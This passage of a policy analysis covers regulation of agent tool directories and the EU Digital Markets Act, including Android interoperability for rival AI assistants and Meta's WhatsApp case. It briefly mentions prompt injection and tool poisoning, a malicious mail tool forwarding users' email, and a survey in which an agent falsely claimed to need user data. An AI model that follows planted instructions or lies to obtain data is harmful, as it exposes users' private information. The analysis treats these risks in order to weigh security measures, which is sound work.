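The paper reports a survey of 650 German app developers in which one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. Those who had quit the business could not answer, so the survey probably understates the effect. But developers may also blame a new law for a project they would have dropped anyway.

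### From phone apps to agent tools

These percentages don't apply directly to tool directories. GDPR imposed continuing duties on developers and threatened their income, while Google says registering an app takes less than ten minutes. An identity check alone should have a much smaller effect on companies. It could still deter volunteers, who have no income from their apps to offset the fee or the loss of anonymity.

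Success is probably hard to predict for agent tools too. Suppose 1,000 people would publish an agent tool this year, and ten of the tools would become widely used. If a new rule deterred 200 of these people at random, two of the ten successes would be lost on average. A directory's operators would not see those two if they studied only the tools they received.

Users often lose less when a tool disappears than when an app does, because many tools connect an agent to an existing service. If a hobbyist decides not to publish her connector for a calendar service, the calendar still works, and the company behind it or another hobbyist can write a replacement. A tool that does something new is harder to replace. The number of tools is a poor measure of innovation, since ten connectors for the same calendar may be little more useful than one good one.

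Tools also take less time to write than apps. Ten minutes of registration is trivial after six months of work on an app, but it adds a sixth to the time spent on a tool that took an hour. Attackers benefit from this speed too. One analysis attributed 1,184 malicious ClawHub skills to only 12 accounts. A $25 fee per account would have cost those publishers $300, less than a month's rent for the password-stealing program the main campaign used. The ID requirement would have hindered them more.

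Coding agents strengthen the case for limiting uploads from new accounts, because one verified person can have an agent write hundreds of tools. Verifying her identity lets a directory ban her, but it doesn't show that she has read the code. Agents could also reduce the harm that strict directories do to users. Someone who can't find a suitable tool can have an agent write one for her own use, if her assistant lets her connect unpublished tools.

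As a compromise modeled on Google's limited accounts, a directory could let newcomers offer a tool to 50 users without ID and require verification only if it spread further. A hobbyist could then find out whether anyone wanted her tool before she paid or gave up her anonymity. The cap would protect users only if attackers could not easily open many accounts, and the directory would also need a way to count a remote server's users.

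## The EU Digital Markets Act and its test for security restrictions

Google controls Android, so it can set entry rules for developers, but in the European Union those rules must comply with the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law on the largest digital platforms. The Act requires certain companies to allow outside apps and rival services, and they can restrict access on security grounds only if the restriction passes a strict test. Google's identity check for Android developers would have to pass that test.

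The European Commission enforces the Act and designates companies as gatekeepers for particular services. Google's designated services include Android, the Play store and Google Search, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). A company has no duties under the Act until the Commission designates it, even if it can keep a tool from most users.

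### What the Act requires

Under Article 6(4), a designated gatekeeper must let users install third-party apps and app stores on its operating system and get them from sources other than its own store. The gatekeeper may still protect the "integrity" of its hardware or operating system, but only through measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and "duly justified by the gatekeeper". Under the same conditions, it may offer non-default settings that help users protect their own security. A phone maker could therefore defend an optional "reviewed tools only" setting more easily than a mandatory one.

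Article 6(7), on interoperability, requires a gatekeeper to give outside services free access to the same features of its designated operating system or virtual assistant that its own services use. The exception covers only integrity, which the gatekeeper may again protect with "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" that it has justified.

Integrity is narrower than security. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) describes a 2025 Commission decision on connecting other companies' devices to iPhones. The Commission found that lawmakers had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for restriction under Article 6(7). It also ruled out refusing a company merely because the gatekeeper doesn't trust it, since nobody else can verify that judgement. On this reading, a tool that could alter system files threatens integrity. A mail tool that sends blind copies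 to a thief fits the exception less well, because it harms the user but leaves the phone working as designed. Other laws, including the GDPR, still apply to the thief.

Article 6(12) requires "fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory" conditions of access to designated app stores, search engines and social networks. The gatekeeper must publish the conditions and offer a way to settle disputes out of court. A store can still review apps and refuse bad ones. But OpenAI reserves the right to remove any tool from its directory for any reason without notice, and that would be hard to defend if the article applied.

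### Applying the test to "only tools reviewed by us may run"

Suppose the owner of a designated phone operating system announces that agents on its phones may run only tools it has reviewed. The owner also makes its own assistant and weather tool. Under the Act, the owner has to justify the rule, and outside developers don't have to prove it is unnecessary.

The owner would first have to name the danger, because "bad tools" is too vague to test. It would then have to show that review reduces this danger and that no measure with a smaller effect on developers would work as well. The answer depends on the danger:

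| Danger | Less restrictive measure | What the measure would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A tool reads other apps' files | A sandbox | Misuse of files the tool needs |
| A stranger publishes under a known company's name | Proof of control over the company's domain | A malicious publisher using his own name |
| A tool changes after approval | A hash check and a new request for consent | Changes to code on a remote server |
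| One tool's description alters calls to another | Separate contexts | Attacks in tasks that need both tools together |
| A tool contains known malware | A scan and a blocklist | New or disguised malware |
| A mail tool abuses the access it needs | Review of only the tools with such access | Reviewers' mistakes and later changes |

The weather tool needs only a city name, so the first five measures make a compulsory review look unnecessary. The mail tool is a harder case because a sandbox would not have stopped postmark-mcp, and the owner could reasonably argue that someone must review tools like it. The owner would still have to explain how stolen email endangers the operating system, or else make the review requirement a setting that users can turn on.

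The owner's best reply is that these measures can fail too, as the Plugin4Shell flaw showed for pinning. If the alternatives leave more risk than a review would, they are not equally effective, and the Act doesn't specify how much extra risk users should accept for openness. But the owner would need evidence, such as attacks that its reviewers caught and the other measures missed.

Proportionality also concerns how the owner runs the review. A two-day review with written reasons and a right of appeal would burden developers much less than one with no deadline. If the owner's own weather tool could skip the review, the claim that safety requires the review would be weak.

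The closest real example is Notarization, Apple's check on apps distributed outside its own store. Wolters Kluwer reported in July 2026 that the Commission was still investigating Notarization under Article 6(4).

### The 2026 decision on Android

On 16 July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to give rival AI services the same access that Gemini has to 11 Android features. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that rivals will be able to respond to their own spoken wake words, read the screen, act in other apps, run in the background and use the AI models already on the phone, all with the user's consent. Google must provide most of this by 1 August 2027. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once.

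The decision gives assistants access to phones. It should also help tool developers, though it doesn't give them access to assistants. On Android, an app can offer assistants tasks, such as "send a message" or "create a note", which work much like tools. Only Google's assistants can use these tasks now. Once rivals can too, a developer who adds one to her app could reach the users of several assistants.

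Another feature, screen automation, lets an assistant operate an app in a separate window as a person would. For example, it can read a shopping list and order each item from a supermarket's app while the user does something else. The app's developer doesn't need to have written a tool for this, but the assistant also reads a great deal of text written by strangers.

### Apple's and Google's security objections

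Google said the requirements "risk undermining vital privacy and security guardrails for millions of Europeans", according to MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026). Apple (2026) had argued this at greater length on 13 May, in response to the Commission's draft. The Android decision doesn't bind Apple, but Apple has its own duties under Article 6(7) and would not want the Commission to apply the same measures to iPhones.

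Apple mainly argues that attackers want the same features that rivals would get. An assistant that can read the screen and act in other apps can leak data or take unwanted actions if it follows a planted instruction. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the assistant has permission to see the decrypted data.

Apple also argued that the draft relied far too heavily on consent screens. It cited a survey of 205 people about permissions for AI agents, in which no participant set appropriate permissions for every type of data and 90% granted too much access. When an agent falsely claimed to need some data, 78.2% agreed to share it. A second survey, of 120 people, found that users of augmented-reality apps confused access to the camera with access to stored photos.

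The survey results are consistent with the tool-poisoning demonstrations, but they are evidence about how people consent to access, and people could just as easily give too much access to Siri or Gemini. Prompt injection affects an owner's assistant as well as its rivals'. The surveys therefore support strict limits on every assistant more than they support reserving features for the owner's.

Apple has had to allow outside app stores on iPhones in the EU since 2024, so researchers could compare iPhone malware rates in the EU and elsewhere, before and after the change. That may provide better evidence on forced openness than Google's malware figure for sideloaded Android apps, which isn't based on such a comparison.

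Apple proposed that a trusted agent inside the operating system should handle sensitive requests. A rival assistant could send it a request to find a flight number in the user's email, for example. The agent would control what data the assistant received, check any proposed action and prompt the user to confirm where necessary. This would exclude fewer rivals than a ban and might stop some attacks. But rivals would depend on the quality of Apple's agent, and if Siri could bypass it, they would not have equal access.

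Because of the dispute, Apple decided not to offer its new Siri AI in the EU when iOS 27 launched. Apple said regulators had rejected all its proposals. The Commission replied that Apple had failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards, and had instead asked for a blanket exemption. Google, by contrast, launched Gemini's features in Europe and left the question of rivals' access until later.

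### Certification as a compromise

The final decision partly addresses the security objections. It allows Google to require rivals to get certified before they can use five of the 11 features: screen automation, tasks offered by other apps, control of system settings, central access to apps' stored data, and suggestions based on what the user is doing.

The European Commission limits how Google can use this power. The criteria must be objective and apply equally to everyone, both Google and independent bodies will certify assistants, and applicants must get an answer within four weeks. Google can't add commercial conditions. It must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and accept applications from 1 May. The Commission also notes that users choose which assistants to install and what each may access, and that EU privacy and cybersecurity laws still apply.

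Wolters Kluwer argues that the Commission has given back some of the control it had taken from Google. The five features are the most valuable to a competing assistant, and some of the conditions are vague, such as the requirement to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke certificates and chooses the body that hears appeals. It can also suspend an assistant when it has a "consistent body of evidence" of harmful practices, but the decision doesn't define how strong that evidence must be. Wolters Kluwer finds this hard to reconcile with the Commission's 2025 position that trust is no basis for refusing access.

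The criticism of the vague conditions is persuasive, because a four-week deadline is little help to a developer who can't tell what would pass. Still, an assistant that can operate a banking app is riskier than a pair of headphones, which may justify a stricter check than the Commission accepted for devices that connect to iPhones. The certificate would also offer limited security if an assistant lets users connect their own MCP servers, because certifiers can't examine every server added later.

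Google asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul all or part of the decision, according to Digital Policy Alert. Under EU law, such a challenge doesn't suspend the deadlines unless the court orders it.

### Meta's terms for AI assistants on WhatsApp

The Commission has also acted on access to WhatsApp, but under ordinary competition law rather than the Digital Markets Act. AI companies had offered their own assistants on WhatsApp through the programming interface that businesses use to connect their systems to it. In October 2025, Meta announced a ban on outside general-purpose assistants, and from 15 January 2026 only Meta AI remained. In March 2026, Meta let rivals back in for a fee.

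On 9 June 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before the ban. The Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the fee for access as equivalent in practice to the earlier ban. These findings are provisional, and the order lasts until the main investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first.

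Meta argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them and that the fee had restored access. The Commission rejected all three arguments in its full decision, published on 20 October, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Ribera (2026) had already said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that Meta only had to return to its earlier practice, without new engineering. If capacity were the real problem, Meta could have capped each assistant's messages, which would have been less restrictive than a ban.

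Meta's complaint that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid business product for free is more reasonable. It called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). A fee based on the cost of carrying the messages might have addressed this complaint without excluding anyone, but the Commission considered Meta's actual fee unaffordable for competitors. Meta said it would appeal.

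The Commission didn't use the Digital Markets Act because none of its duties covered the case, according to Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*. The Act requires Meta to open WhatsApp to rival messaging services, but not to let AI assistants use its business interface. The law firm adds that withdrawing access a dominant company has already given is easier to challenge than refusing it from the start. The same reasoning could protect a tool developer that the provider of a dominant assistant admits and later removes. But it could also make companies more cautious about opening their products.

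### Whether the Act covers AI assistants and tool directories

The Commission does not appear to have designated any AI assistant or directory of agent tools. Gemini is not among Google's designated services in the July 2026 list, but the Android decision affects it because Android is designated. The Act already covers "virtual assistants", so the Commission could designate one without a change in the law.

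A company normally qualifies as a gatekeeper if it has a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and either EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or a market value of at least €75 billion. ChatGPT's directory listed almost 900 apps in April 2026, so it would have had far fewer than 10,000 business users even if a different European company had written each app. The Commission can still designate a service below these thresholds after a market investigation.

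If the Commission designated ChatGPT as a virtual assistant, several duties would address the ways in which an owner could favour itself:

- OpenAI could not rank its own hotel-booking service above competitors' services when ChatGPT presented options to the user.
- It could not use private data from a competitor's plugin to compete with that plugin.
- Outside services would be entitled to the same features of the assistant as OpenAI's own services, subject to the integrity exception.

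These duties would not necessarily open the directory. The right in Article 6(4) to install outside apps and stores applies only to operating systems. The fair access duty in Article 6(12) would apply only if the Commission designated the directory as an app store. The Act defines an app as a product or service that runs on an operating system, so a plugin that is only a connection to a remote server may not qualify. The Commission must review the Act, including its list of services, every three years and could propose adding tool directories.
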